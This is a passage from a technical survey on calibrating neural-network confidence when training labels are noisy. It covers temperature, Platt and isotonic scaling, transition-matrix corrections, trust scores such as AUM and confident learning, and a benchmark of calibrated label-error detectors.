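Raising confidence can also help when a fixed threshold excludes too many correct predictions. *Be Confident! Towards Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks via Confidence Calibration* (2021) tested this on networks that classify the nodes of a graph, using thresholds between 0.8 and 0.99 to choose pseudo-labels. Self-training gave higher accuracy with calibrated confidence than without it. The paper attributes this to calibration moving more correct predictions into the high-confidence range while leaving wrong ones almost unchanged. If so, the method improved the ranking of predictions by confidence as well as the level of confidence. The paper's claim that the pseudo-labels became more accurate is based on the classifier's final accuracy.

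These domain-adaptation and graph methods choose pseudo-labels for unlabelled examples, so those examples have no wrong observed labels to memorise. In a network that cleans its own training labels, sharpening would also strengthen the errors it has memorised.

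## Measuring and rescaling probabilities after training

An engineer can also adjust a trained network's probabilities without changing the network itself. This usually means fitting only a few numbers, so it takes far less computation than retraining with a penalty or smoothed labels. But fitting those numbers requires labeled examples to measure how far off the probabilities are, and in a noisy dataset some of those labels are wrong too.

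### Predictions on images the network has not seen

Training images are a poor guide to a network's calibration once it has memorised them, because its expected calibration error (ECE) against the observed labels is then zero, however many of those labels are wrong.

Cross-validation gives every image a prediction from a network that was not trained on that image's label. The engineer splits the 10,000 images into five groups of 2,000 and trains five networks, each on four of the groups. Each network then predicts labels for the remaining group. *ActiveLab* (Goh and Mueller, 2023) uses this procedure before deciding which examples people should label again. Cross-validation takes five training runs, and each network learns from only 8,000 images. It also doesn't remove consistent labelling errors. If crowd workers often label huskies "wolf", all five networks will learn to do the same.

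### Observed or clean labels as the target

With two classes and 20% symmetric noise, the earlier formula for the noisy posterior also applies to groups of predictions. If a share A of the held-out predictions at some confidence is correct, then

share matching the observed label = 0.2 + 0.6 × A

This share is at most 0.8, so a network calibrated to the observed labels never gives a confidence above 80%. Solving for A converts that confidence into the share of predictions that are correct. For example, a confidence of 74% means that (0.74 − 0.2)/0.6 = 90% of the predictions are correct.

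Whether to use probabilities on the observed scale or the clean scale depends on the next step. Zheng and colleagues' threshold for doubtful labels applies to the noisy posterior, so it needs the observed scale. Estimating the number of errors in a set of pseudo-labels requires the clean scale.

### Measuring where the next step will act

An average over all predictions may not reflect the ones used to correct labels. If a rule accepts predictions above 0.9, the engineer needs the accuracy of those predictions, separately for each class if possible. If that accuracy is near 85%, checking 200 randomly chosen accepted predictions by hand estimates it with a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. With 20 checks per class, the standard error for a class with similar accuracy is about 8 points.

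If a procedure changes a label only when the network disagrees with it, the network's confidence needs to be calibrated on those disagreements. In the running example, the network is right on 85% of all images. It disagrees with 1,200 correct labels, and is wrong each time. It also disagrees with about 1,970 wrong labels, and is right in 1,700 of those cases. The network is therefore right in only 54% of its disagreements, so a confidence of 85% would be far too high for them, even though it is perfectly calibrated over all images.

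Small samples also inflate the ECE because it sums absolute gaps, so chance deviations in different bins cannot cancel. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, simulated a perfectly calibrated predictor and estimated its ECE from noisy labels on 8,000 examples. The estimate averaged 1.3 points, although the true value was zero. A common variant, adaptive ECE, puts the same number of predictions in every bin, so no bin depends on a handful of examples.

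### Correcting the measurement with a transition matrix

Penso (2025), in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, uses the noise rate to estimate clean accuracy from noisy labels. With K classes and symmetric noise at rate ε, the estimate for each bin is

accuracy = (share matching − ε/(K − 1)) / (1 − ε − ε/(K − 1))

In the running example, if 68.3% of the predictions in a bin match the observed labels, the bin's estimated accuracy is (0.683 − 0.022)/0.778 = 85%. The calculation requires only the proportion of wrong labels, not which labels are wrong.

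For other kinds of noise, Penso counts how often each predicted class occurs with each observed label in a bin, then multiplies these counts by the inverse of the transition matrix to estimate the counts for clean labels. For example, if 10% of class 0 labels flip to 1 and 30% of class 1 labels flip to 0, the transition matrix has rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.7).

| | Observed label 0 | Observed label 1 | Estimated clean label 0 | Estimated clean label 1 |
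|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted 0 | 42 | 8 | 45 | 5 |
| Predicted 1 | 21 | 29 | 10 | 40 |

Only 71 predictions match the observed labels, but the estimate is that 85 are correct.

The method assumes that, within each class, label errors are unrelated to the network's predictions. Memorised training images violate this assumption, as do blurred images that mislead both the crowd worker and the network. Wrong predictions then match wrong labels more often than the formula allows, so the estimated accuracy is too high. The division also magnifies sampling errors. With two classes, it multiplies them by 1.7 at 20% noise and by 5 at 40%.

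Penso used the corrected accuracies to choose the temperature in temperature scaling. Without the correction, wrong labels can turn an overconfident network into an underconfident one. Suppose a two-class network gives every prediction a confidence of 97% and is right 85% of the time. A temperature of 2.0 lowers its confidence to 85%. But if 20% of the labels used for fitting are wrong, only 71% of predictions match those labels, so the fitted temperature is 3.9 and the confidence falls to 71%.

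The same thing happened in Penso's experiments on medical images. All the networks in this table are ResNet-50 models trained on clean labels. Only the labels used to fit the temperature were noisy, with 20% symmetric noise. The figures are adaptive ECE on clean test labels, in percentage points.

| Dataset | No rescaling | Temperature from clean labels | From noisy labels | From noisy labels, corrected |
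|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays (ChestX-ray14) | 4.59 | 1.63 | 11.81 | 1.52 |
| Skin lesions (HAM10000) | 3.51 | 1.98 | 18.75 | 3.04 |
| Colon tissue (PathMNIST) | 11.50 | 2.23 | 13.00 | 2.42 |

Over three network designs and three datasets, fitting to noisy labels without a correction worsened calibration in eight of nine cases.

These corrections used the true noise rate. In a more realistic test, the training labels were noisy too and Penso estimated the transition matrix during training. With 20% noise, the corrected temperature still beat the uncorrected one on every dataset. On the skin images, however, not rescaling at all gave the lowest error, 4.8 points, compared with 6.5 for the corrected temperature and 19.1 for the uncorrected one. On a class-balanced set of chest X-rays, even the uncorrected temperature cut the error from 21.3 to 10.5 points, because that network was so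 overconfident that it needed a high temperature anyway.

The estimated matrix failed on the full set of chest X-rays, where more than 60% of images are labeled "no finding". With 5% noise, the error was 12.8 points with the estimated matrix, 5.9 with no correction and 4.3 with the true matrix. Penso attributes this to the lack of a reliable way to estimate the matrix when classes are unbalanced.

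### Several unreliable labels per example

If several people have labelled each example, their agreement provides information about their error rates. Hanada and Futami's method covers two classes, 0 and 1. For each annotator, let a be the probability of answering 1 when the clean label is 0, and b the probability of answering 1 when it is 1. They replace each answer with

corrected label = (answer − a) / (b − a)

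With a = 0.1 and b = 0.7, an answer of 1 becomes 1.5 and an answer of 0 becomes −1/6. Neither is a possible label, but their average equals the clean label. When the clean label is 1, the annotator answers 1 in 70% of cases, so the average is 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 1/6 = 1. When the clean label is 0, the average is 0. Corrected labels can therefore replace clean ones in the ECE, which uses only averages within bins.

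One annotator's answers aren't enough to determine the error rates. If 40% of the answers are 1, the annotator could be perfect and 40% of the examples could be positive. Or 20% of the examples could be positive, and the annotator could also be answering 1 for a quarter of the negative ones. If three annotators make errors independently, their pattern of agreement is enough to work out the rates.

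Two annotators are enough if the engineer divides the examples into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group with different shares of positives. In each group, the engineer measures how often each annotator answers 1 and how often both do. These six measurements determine six unknowns, which are a and b for each annotator and the share of positives in each group. The engineer must also assume that each annotator answers 1 more often when the correct answer is 1 than when it is 0.

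Hanada and Futami tested the correction on four datasets about people. They treated the original labels as clean and simulated two to four annotators. They compared fitting to the annotators' average answer with fitting to corrected labels. Besides temperature scaling, they tried replacing each confidence with the average label in its bin. The figures are ECE against the original labels, in percentage points.

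| Dataset | No rescaling | Temperature, average answer | Temperature, corrected | Bins, average answer | Bins, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | 6.58 | 12.22 | 3.00 | 9.17 | 0.80 |
| CreditDefault | 8.43 | 12.50 | 5.54 | 9.06 | 1.51 |
| HMDA | 6.44 | 15.33 | 4.44 | 11.39 | 0.79 |
| MEPS | 10.65 | 19.12 | 12.09 | 10.56 | 2.39 |

The correction always improved on the average answer, but on MEPS the corrected temperature was still worse than no rescaling. The simulated annotators' error rates also depended only on the class, as the method assumes.

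Real annotators may not behave this way, so Hanada and Futami also used the human labels of CIFAR-10N, with the classes merged into animals and vehicles. When they measured ECE against the average human answer, fitting bins to that answer cut it from 2.8 to 0.45 points, while fitting them to corrected labels raised it to 4.3. When they measured it against the original CIFAR-10 labels, only fitting to corrected labels improved calibration, so an engineer with only the uncorrected crowd labels would have chosen the worse method.

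### When people disagree about the right label

The examples so far have each had one correct label, but some images are ambiguous. If 70% of people see a cat and 30% see a dog, a confidence of 70% in "cat" may be the best description. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) argues that models should be calibrated to the distribution of human answers in such cases. A majority vote labels all such images "cat", so fitting a temperature to those labels pushes the confidence towards 100%.

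They tested this on CIFAR-10H, which has about 51 human labels for each CIFAR-10 test image, and ChaosNLI, which has 100 judgements of whether one sentence follows from the other for each sentence pair. They fitted one temperature to majority labels, one to a single randomly drawn human label per example, and one to all the human labels. The figures are ECE in percentage points, measured against randomly drawn human labels.

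| Network and dataset | No rescaling | Majority labels | One human label | All human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10H | 4.97 | 4.29 | 1.45 | 1.51 |
| ViT-B/16, CIFAR-10H | 4.99 | 4.48 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| RoBERTa-Large, ChaosNLI | 27.79 | 10.55 | 2.82 | 3.22 |
| DeBERTa-v3, ChaosNLI | 35.97 | 11.63 | 3.20 | 3.45 |

One label per example was enough because a single temperature depends on averages over thousands of examples. If ten similar images each have one label, seven "cat" and three "dog", the labels together show the 70% share for "cat". More flexible methods fitted to majority labels did no better. On ResNet-50, adjusting the scores with a full matrix of weights gave an ECE of 4.46 points with majority labels and 1.25 with all human labels.

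If only majority labels are available, Tao and colleagues suggest smoothing them before fitting the temperature. The smoothing rate is 1 minus the network's average confidence in the majority label. This reduced the ECE to 1.57 points for ResNet-50 and 4.16 for RoBERTa-Large. But because the rate comes from the network's unscaled confidence, not from a measure of disagreement, a very overconfident network would lead to too little smoothing.

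*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) compared temperatures fitted to single labels with temperatures fitted to human label distributions. Fitting to the distributions improved the Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted and target probabilities, by only 0.002 to 0.003 on CIFAR-10H, compared with 0.045 to 0.134 on ChaosNLI.

The ChaosNLI gap probably has more than one cause. Dogah fitted the single-label temperature on an ordinary validation set and the other temperature on half of the test set. ChaosNLI consists of unusually ambiguous sentence pairs, so the second temperature also had the advantage of being fitted on examples like those it was tested on. Tao and colleagues fitted all their temperatures on the same examples, which makes their comparison cleaner.

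Penso finds, as do Tao and colleagues, that labels that differ from the majority or the clean label raise the fitted temperature. Penso treats this as a distortion to remove, while Tao and colleagues treat the rise from 2.03 to 3.18 on ResNet-50 as an improvement. One label per image isn't enough to tell which view is right, because a minority opinion and a careless error look the same. It makes sense to treat minority answers as errors when the goal is a single best label for each image, and to keep them when the goal is soft labels that reflect human opinion.

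### Temperature, Platt and isotonic scaling

Temperature scaling changes the softmax formula to

p_k = exp(z_k/T) / (exp(z_1/T) + … + exp(z_K/T))

The usual method fits the temperature T by minimizing average cross-entropy on held-out examples, with the network's weights fixed. Temperatures above 1 lower confidence and temperatures below 1 raise it. For scores of 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 2 changes the probabilities from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19.

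Platt scaling was designed for two classes. If s is the score of class 1 minus that of class 0, then

probability of class 1 = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w × s + c)))

The engineer fits w and c, again by minimising cross-entropy. With c = 0, this is temperature scaling with T = 1/w. The constant c shifts all predictions towards one class, which helps if a network systematically favours the other. It can also change the predicted class. For example, with a score difference of 0.2, setting w = 0.5 and c = −0.3 lowers the probability of class 1 from 55% to 45%. Versions for more than two classes fit a weight and a constant for each class.

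The extra constant helped in Hanada and Futami's tests. With corrected labels, Platt scaling had a lower ECE than temperature scaling on all four datasets. On MEPS, its ECE was 3.4 points, compared with 12.1 for temperature scaling.

Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. It sorts the held-out predictions by confidence and gives each a value of 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Wherever a value is lower than the one before it, the method replaces both with their average, and it repeats this until no decreases remain. Five predictions with confidences of 0.55, 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95 might have the values 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1. Averaging the second and third gives 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. The method can follow any non-decreasing curve, but it needs many examples. With only these five, it assigns 100% confidence based on two correct predictions.

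Dogah fitted a separate isotonic curve for each class and rescaled the resulting probabilities to sum to 1. The advantage of fitting to human label distributions remained in all nine combinations of network and dataset, so it does not depend on temperature scaling.

For label cleaning, the methods differ in which decisions they can change.

| Method | Can change the predicted class | Can change the ranking by confidence |
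|---|---|---|
| One temperature, two classes | No | No |
| One temperature, three or more classes | No | Yes |
| Platt scaling | Yes | Yes |
| Isotonic, one curve for the top confidence | No | Only by creating ties |
| Isotonic, one curve per class | Yes | Yes |

### What one temperature cannot change

Rescaling with a single temperature never changes the predicted class, because dividing them all by the same positive number preserves the order of the scores. A procedure that replaces every label with the predicted class therefore produces the same dataset at every temperature.

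With two classes, temperature scaling can't change the ranking by confidence either. If d is the difference between the two scores, the confidence is 1/(1 + exp(−d/T)), which increases with d at any temperature. The same holds for the probability of the observed label, so scaling doesn't change the order of labels ranked by how doubtful they are.

Temperature scaling can only change how many predictions pass a fixed threshold, and moving the threshold has the same effect. For example, a confidence of 0.95 corresponds to odds of 19 to 1. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of the odds, so the original odds were 19 × 19 = 361 to 1, or a confidence of 0.997. Accepting predictions above 0.95 after scaling is therefore the same as accepting those above 0.997 before it. Calibration makes the threshold easier to interpret, but an engineer who tunes the threshold on checked examples could select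 the same predictions without it.

With three or more classes, confidence depends on all the rival scores, so the ranking can change, as in the earlier example of images A and B.

| Scores | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, −10 | 0.731 | 0.622 |
| 3, 1, 1 | 0.787 | 0.576 |

At very low temperatures, the ranking depends on how far the top score is above the second-highest, which is 1 for the first image and 2 for the second. At very high temperatures, it depends on how far the top score is above the average, which is 4.7 for the first image and 1.3 for the second. A fitted temperature falls between these extremes, but the fit minimises cross-entropy, so it doesn't necessarily improve the ranking.

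Joy, Pinto and colleagues (2022), in *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration*, object that a temperature above 1 lowers the confidence of right and wrong predictions alike. They train a small extra network to choose a temperature for each image from the classifier's internal features. This can't change the predicted class, but it can change how images rank by confidence, even with two classes, by lowering confidence mostly on images that resemble earlier mistakes. They report a lower ECE on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet.

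The additional network learns to recognize mistakes from its training labels, so wrong labels can mislead it. In Tao and colleagues' tests with majority labels, another method that sets a temperature for each example did slightly worse than using a single temperature on both CIFAR-10H and ChaosNLI.

### Where temperature scaling fails and mixup may do better

Chidambaram and Ge (2023), in *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps*, proved that even the best possible temperature can leave large errors. Their theorem concerns k classes of similar size, many of which overlap with a few others, so that the same input could belong to more than one class. At least a share 1 − α of each overlapping class lies in the shared region. The theorem makes two main assumptions about the network:

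- On every training example, the score of the observed class exceeds every other score by more than log k, and the other scores are close to each other.
- The score of the observed class changes little in a small neighbourhood around many training examples.

Under these conditions, the average KL divergence between the true probabilities and the rescaled ones is at least a constant times

(1 − α − 1/k) × log k

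This holds even if the engineer chooses the temperature with full knowledge of the true probabilities.

In a simplified case, there are 100 classes and an image is equally likely to be a cat or a dog. The network has memorised a similar image labelled "cat", so it gives "cat" a high score and all other classes the same low score. The best temperature lowers "cat" to 50% but spreads the other 50% evenly over 99 classes, leaving "dog" with only 0.5%. No temperature can raise "dog" above the 98 irrelevant classes. The KL divergence from the true probabilities is half of log 99, or 2.3, compared with 3.9 for an even split over all classes. Both figures grow in proportion to the log of the number of classes, and in this sense temperature scaling becomes no better than random guessing when there are many classes.

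Mixup can avoid this because blends of cats and dogs fill the shared region, and the network has to give both classes some probability there. Chidambaram and Ge proved that the error then stays below a constant, however large the overlap or the number of classes. The proof needs further assumptions, including wide gaps between classes that don't overlap and a version of mixup that blends one more example than the input has dimensions, which is impractical for images.

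In their experiments, they therefore used ordinary mixup. They paired each class with another and changed 0%, 25% or 50% of its labels to the partner class. They then trained a ResNeXt-50 network either normally, followed by temperature scaling, or with mixup and no rescaling. The figures are average cross-entropy on test images.

| Dataset | Label noise | Temperature scaling | Mixup |
|---|---|---|---|
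| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 2.01 | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-10 | 25% | 3.21 | 1.31 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50% | 5.95 | 1.77 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0% | 5.50 | 2.46 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50% | 8.02 | 3.54 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0% | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 50% | 4.18 | 1.50 |

Mixup did better in every comparison, even on SVHN, where the normally trained network classified more test images correctly. Its advantage there therefore isn't due to accuracy.

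Several of the temperature-scaling losses are too high to reflect the best temperature. A very high temperature gives every class the same probability, which produces a loss of log 10 = 2.30 with ten classes and log 100 = 4.61 with 100. A well-fitted temperature should do about as well or better, but the table contains losses of 5.95 and 8.02. Either the fitting stopped too early or the images used for it differed from the test images in some important way. With 50% noise on CIFAR-10, mixup's advantage over the best temperature may be about 0.5 or less, rather than 4.2.

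The same problem affects the test on two overlapping clusters of points. At the largest overlap, the loss was 4.30 with temperature scaling and 0.82 with mixup, but assigning each class a probability of 0.5 would have given a loss of 0.69, lower than either. These experiments are therefore weak evidence of how badly temperature scaling fails in practice, though the theorem does not depend on them.

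### Rescaling before people relabel examples

ActiveLab uses temperature scaling in a procedure that improves labels, although people supply the new labels. In each round, it trains a classifier and then picks the examples for which another human label should help most. Goh and Mueller rescale the classifier's probabilities before this selection because the classifier influences the data used to train the next one, so overconfidence could reinforce itself.

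The method sets the temperature to the value that best fits the annotators' labels, using cross-validated predictions. When annotators disagree on an example, the target is the share of them who gave each label. The method does not correct for annotator errors, so it calibrates the classifier to the observed labels rather than to clean ones.

Each labelled example then gets a trust score for its current best label, and the examples with the lowest scores go to another annotator. The score is a weighted average of three kinds of estimate:

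- the classifier's rescaled probability for the label
- an even split over the classes, which lowers the scores of examples with few annotations
- for each annotator, an estimate of how likely the label is to be correct given that annotator's answer

The weights reflect how often the classifier agrees with the best labels and how often each annotator agrees with the others.

A similar weighted vote chooses the best label itself, and here a temperature can change the outcome. Suppose there are ten classes, the only annotator says "cat", and typical annotators are right 85% of the time. The annotator's vote is 85% for "cat" and about 2% for "dog", a lead of 83 points for "cat". An overconfident classifier assigns 97% to "dog" and 3% to "cat", a lead of 94 points for "dog". If both votes have the same weight, "dog" wins. If the vote uses probabilities rescaled at a temperature of 2, the classifier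 still predicts "dog", but its lead falls to 70 points and "cat" wins.

Goh and Mueller compared the accuracy of the final classifier when examples were chosen by ActiveLab and by other methods. One test, which involved only relabelling, began with 2,000 labelled sensor readings from a robot, used simulated annotators with a 20% error rate, and added 100 labels per round. ActiveLab gave the best results, ahead of a method designed for relabelling. They write that the calibration step improved several of the methods they tried, but they don't report results with and without it, so the size of its contribution is unknown.

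### How little evidence there is on label cleaning

Very little of this evidence isolates the effect of temperature scaling on label cleaning. Penso, Hanada and Futami, Tao and colleagues, and Dogah measured the quality of probabilities and did not correct any labels. Chidambaram and Ge did not correct labels either. Goh and Mueller improved labels but did not publish an ablation of the rescaling. Chibane and colleagues come closer with a benchmark of calibrated detectors, but detectors only find wrong labels and do not replace them with the right ones.

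A direct test would keep the network and correction rule fixed, change only the temperature, and count the remaining wrong labels. Changing the temperature cannot change this count if the rule replaces every label with the top class. For a rule with a fixed threshold, the comparison should include an unscaled network with a tuned threshold, since otherwise a gain may show only that the original threshold was badly chosen. The test is more interesting for soft labels and weighted votes, because the temperature changes how much each prediction counts.

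## Selecting which examples to trust

Most cleaning procedures give each example a trust score, keep the examples with high scores, and discard or relabel the rest. Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, break such methods into three parts: how they measure agreement between a network and a label, how they combine several measurements, and whether the network trained on the example being scored. These choices determine how much harm overconfidence can do.

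### Four trust scores

Suppose an image of a cat in the running example has the observed label "dog", and every network gives almost no probability to the eight classes other than cat and dog.

The simplest score is small loss, which uses the trained network's cross-entropy on the observed label. This is −log of the probability the network gives that label, and a lower loss means more trust. If the network has begun to memorise the image, its raw score for the observed label, "dog", may be 1 point above its score for "cat". It then gives "dog" a probability of 73%, so the loss is 0.31 and the label looks fairly reliable.

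The area under the margin, or AUM, also takes account of earlier stages of training. Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, average the margin (the raw score of the observed class minus the highest other one) over T points in training:

AUM = (margin_1 + … + margin_T) / T

Early in training, the other cat images push the prediction for this image towards "cat", and only its own label pushes it towards "dog". Its margin might be −3, −2 and −1 at the first three checkpoints and 1 at the last. The AUM is then −1.25, which marks the label as doubtful even though the final network predicts it.

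An image's held-out confidence is the average probability that networks not trained on that image assign to its observed label. If the observed label is "dog" and four such networks assign it 5%, 10%, 10% and 55%, the held-out confidence is 20%.

Agreement is the share of those networks whose top prediction is the observed label. One of the four predicts the observed label, "dog", so agreement is 0.25.

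| Trust score | Mislabelled cat | Can overconfidence do harm through its level? | Through the ranking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small loss | 0.31 | Yes, with a fixed threshold | Yes, after memorisation or if some classes are more overconfident |
| AUM from raw scores | −1.25 | Yes, with a fixed threshold | Only if the overconfidence is uneven |
| Held-out confidence | 0.20 | Yes, with a fixed threshold | Yes, because one very confident network can dominate the average |
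| Agreement | 0.25 | No | Only if it changes which class comes first |

For example, if the fourth held-out network gave "dog" 99% instead of 55%, held-out confidence would rise from 0.20 to 0.31, but agreement would stay at 0.25.

Dividing all raw scores by one temperature divides every AUM by the same number, so the ranking stays the same for any number of classes. The ranking can change if the margins are differences between probabilities, as in the version that Chibane and colleagues tested. Suppose image A has raw margins of 6 and −2 at two checkpoints and image B has 1 and 1. Their AUMs are 2 and 1, so A ranks higher. With two classes, the average probability margins are 0.12 for A and 0.46 for B, so B ranks higher. A temperature of 4 changes these averages to 0.20 and 0.12, so A ranks higher again.

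### Setting the cut-off with planted errors

A ranking does not show where to stop trusting labels. DivideMix finds a cut-off by fitting two curves to the losses. Pleiss and colleagues instead find one by deliberately mislabelling some images. In the running example, they would assign about 909 randomly chosen images (10,000 divided by 11) to a made-up eleventh class. The network can learn these labels only by memorising them, so their margins should resemble those of real errors.

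The method flags each remaining image whose AUM is at or below the 99th percentile of the planted images' AUMs. A second run with different planted images assesses the 909 that the first run could not. Both runs stop when the learning rate is first cut, before the network has memorised much. If the network's raw scores are all too large by the same factor, the cut-off scales by that factor too, so the method does not need calibrated probabilities.

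On CIFAR-100 without added noise, the method removed 13% of the images and lowered the test error from 33.0% to 31.8%. On CIFAR-10 with 40% asymmetric noise, it lowered the error only from 43.7% with ordinary training to 41.3%, while training on just the correctly labelled images gave 10.8%. The network learns such noise as a pattern, so real label errors have higher margins than planted ones, and many pass the cut-off.

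### Confident learning and its thresholds

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, use a separate threshold for each class. Their method works as follows:

1. Compute held-out probabilities for every example by cross-validation.
2. For each class, set the threshold to the average probability of that class among examples with that observed label.
3. For each example, find the classes whose probability reaches their threshold. If there are several, take the most probable.
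4. Flag the example if this class differs from the observed label. If no class reaches its threshold, don't count the example at all.

In the running example, a network that has learned the noisy posterior assigns "cat" a probability of 80% for clear cat images and about 2% for other images. Of the images labelled "cat", 80% are cats, so the threshold is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.022 ≈ 0.64. Every clear cat image exceeds this threshold and no other image does, so the method finds all the errors.

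The thresholds also absorb some errors in the probabilities. If the network inflates every "dog" probability by 10 points, the average rises by 10 points too, and each image stays on the same side of the threshold. More generally, the outcome does not change if the network outputs

a × (ideal probability) + b

where a is positive and both constants may differ between classes. Northcutt and colleagues proved that the method then identifies the label errors exactly, under three conditions. The noise must depend only on the class, no example may pass two thresholds, and images of a class must be more likely than any others to receive that class's label. Comparing the observed label with the network's top prediction lacks this protection, because an inflated class wins too many comparisons.

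Errors in predicted probabilities that vary between examples do no harm as long as no probability crosses its threshold. In one of the paper's examples, a dog is labeled "fox", the "dog" threshold is 0.8 and the ideal probability of "dog" is 0.9. The method still finds the label error if the network underestimates that probability by up to 0.1.

The thresholds offset most, but not all, of the overconfidence caused by overly large raw scores. This kind of overconfidence does not fit the formula, because a temperature changes probabilities nonlinearly. Suppose the ideal probability of "dog" is 0.9 for half the images labelled "dog" and 0.6 for the other half, so the threshold is their average, 0.75. With two classes, doubling all raw scores changes these probabilities to 0.99 and 0.69, and the threshold to 0.84. An image labelled "cat" with an ideal "dog" probability of 0.70 should fall below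 the threshold, but its new probability is just under 0.845, so the method flags it.

Northcutt and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with asymmetric label noise, using four noise patterns at each noise level. They removed the flagged images and trained a ResNet-50 on the rest.

| Share of wrong labels | No removal | Remove labels that differ from the top prediction | Remove labels flagged by class thresholds |
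|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 78.2–79.2% | 89.4–90.2% | 90.9–91.3% |
| 40% | 57.3–60.8% | 83.2–84.2% | 86.6–86.9% |

Most of the gain comes from removing disagreements, and the thresholds add about 1 to 1.5 points at 20% noise and 3 points at 40%. CIFAR-10's classes are all the same size, so this test provides little evidence about rare classes, where the thresholds might matter more.

### A benchmark of calibrated detectors

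Chibane and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether calibration improves selection. They used 19 text and tabular datasets, with 1,910 to 200,000 examples and two to seven classes. The labels came from hand-written rules, so the noise was instance-dependent. Between 3% and 50% of the labels were wrong.

Chibane and colleagues used the four trust scores above as detectors, computing AUM from probabilities. For each detector, they trained linear classifiers, calibrated them with isotonic regression or Platt scaling, and scored every training example. They then removed the lowest-scoring 10%, 20%, and so on up to 90% of examples, and trained a new linear classifier on the rest each time. By default, they calibrated on half of the validation set, using clean labels.

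The table shows the number of datasets on which calibrating the detector made the final classifier better, no different or worse. Log loss is the average cross-entropy on test examples. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies within each class, so rare classes count as much as common ones.

| Detector | Log loss, isotonic | Log loss, Platt | Balanced accuracy, isotonic | Balanced accuracy, Platt |
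|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small loss | 14 / 2 / 3 | 16 / 2 / 1 | 13 / 2 / 4 | 16 / 1 / 2 |
| AUM | 15 / 3 / 1 | 14 / 3 / 2 | 12 / 3 / 4 | 13 / 2 / 4 |
| Held-out confidence | 12 / 3 / 4 | 14 / 2 / 3 | 13 / 3 / 3 | 12 / 1 / 6 |
| Agreement | 13 / 3 / 3 | 12 / 5 / 2 | 11 / 5 / 3 | 9 / 7 / 3 |

They report that the improvement was statistically significant for every detector and both calibration methods. A few dozen calibration examples were enough to see a benefit, and the gains levelled off in the hundreds.

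Log loss was the main measure, but it also improves when the final classifier is less overconfident. On Bioresponse, a table of chemical data with 46% wrong labels, calibration with AUM and isotonic regression cut the log loss from 0.88 to 0.67. That is only slightly better than the 0.69 from always giving both classes 50%. The calibrated pipeline even beat training on only the correctly labelled examples, which scored 0.72. Balanced accuracy rose only from 60% to 64%.

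The balanced-accuracy results still support the main finding, although the gains are uneven. With AUM and isotonic regression, the average gain was about 4 points but the median was 1. More than half of the total gain came from Amazon reviews (67% to 85%), Yelp reviews (69% to 86%) and the email collection Spambase (69% to 82%). On all three, balanced accuracy with the uncalibrated detector was no better than without filtering.

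### Why rare classes benefit

Without calibration, the detectors removed examples of minority classes faster than other examples, but with it they removed both at about the same rate. Chibane and colleagues explain that classifiers trained on unbalanced data tend to be underconfident about rare classes, which makes correct labels of those classes look doubtful.

For example, a spam filter might give message A, labelled "spam", a 30% probability of being spam, and message B, labelled "legitimate", a 40% probability. The trust scores are 0.30 for A and 0.60 for B, so A's label is more suspect. But suppose that among checked messages, 60% of those with a predicted probability near 30% were spam, as were 75% of those near 40%. After calibration, the trust scores are 0.60 for A and 0.25 for B, so B's label is now more suspect.

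Something similar happened in their example with real text messages, about 90% of which were legitimate. Before calibration, the five messages with the lowest AUM were all labelled "spam", but only two of those labels were wrong. The other three messages were real spam, two of them identical, and removing these three would have left the classifier with fewer correct examples of the rare class. After calibration, the five lowest scores belonged to four messages labelled "legitimate" and one labelled "spam". Three of the five labels were wrong, including those of two nearly identical advertisements for a Nokia phone that the rules had missed.

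This is a change from two errors to three in a list of five, and it did not lead to a better classifier. With AUM, the log loss on this dataset was 0.13 with or without calibration, and balanced accuracy was 84% without calibration or with Platt scaling and 83% with isotonic regression. But small loss with Platt scaling improved balanced accuracy from 84% to 90%.

Fifteen of the 19 datasets have only two classes, which limits how calibration can help. Both calibration methods normally preserve the order of examples by predicted probability, such as the probability that a message is spam. Small loss therefore ranks messages labelled "spam" in the same order as before, apart from ties, and does the same for those labelled "legitimate". Calibration can only change how the two groups rank against each other, so most of its benefit for small loss must come from correcting the balance between classes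 rather than from recognising individual errors better.

Equal removal rates are not always desirable either. If a rare class really has more wrong labels, a good detector should remove more of its examples. Chibane and colleagues evaluated the final classifier but did not measure what share of the labels flagged by the calibrated detectors was wrong.

### How far the benchmark supports calibration

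Chibane and colleagues also calibrated the detectors on labels with the same kind of errors as the training set. Calibration then no longer improved the results overall. They were only "not significantly worse" than without it, and the datasets were split evenly between gains and losses. This does not support their conclusion that calibration seems "consistently beneficial" regardless of noise in the calibration set. It suggests that much of the benefit came from the clean labels, which the uncalibrated detectors did not use for scoring. A stricter comparison would let the uncalibrated detectors use the same labels, for instance to choose a separate cut-off for each class.

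The tuning also relied on clean labels. For each detector and dataset, the experiments compared 1,440 pipelines with different training settings and shares of examples removed, and kept the one with the lowest log loss on clean validation data. An engineer without such data would have to guess what share of examples to remove.

The benchmark tested only linear classifiers. For deep networks, Chibane and colleagues suggest temperature scaling, but it may not bring the same benefit. With two classes, as explained earlier, it changes neither how examples rank by loss nor the top predictions that agreement depends on, so Platt scaling is closer to what the benchmark tested.

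### A simpler adjustment for each class

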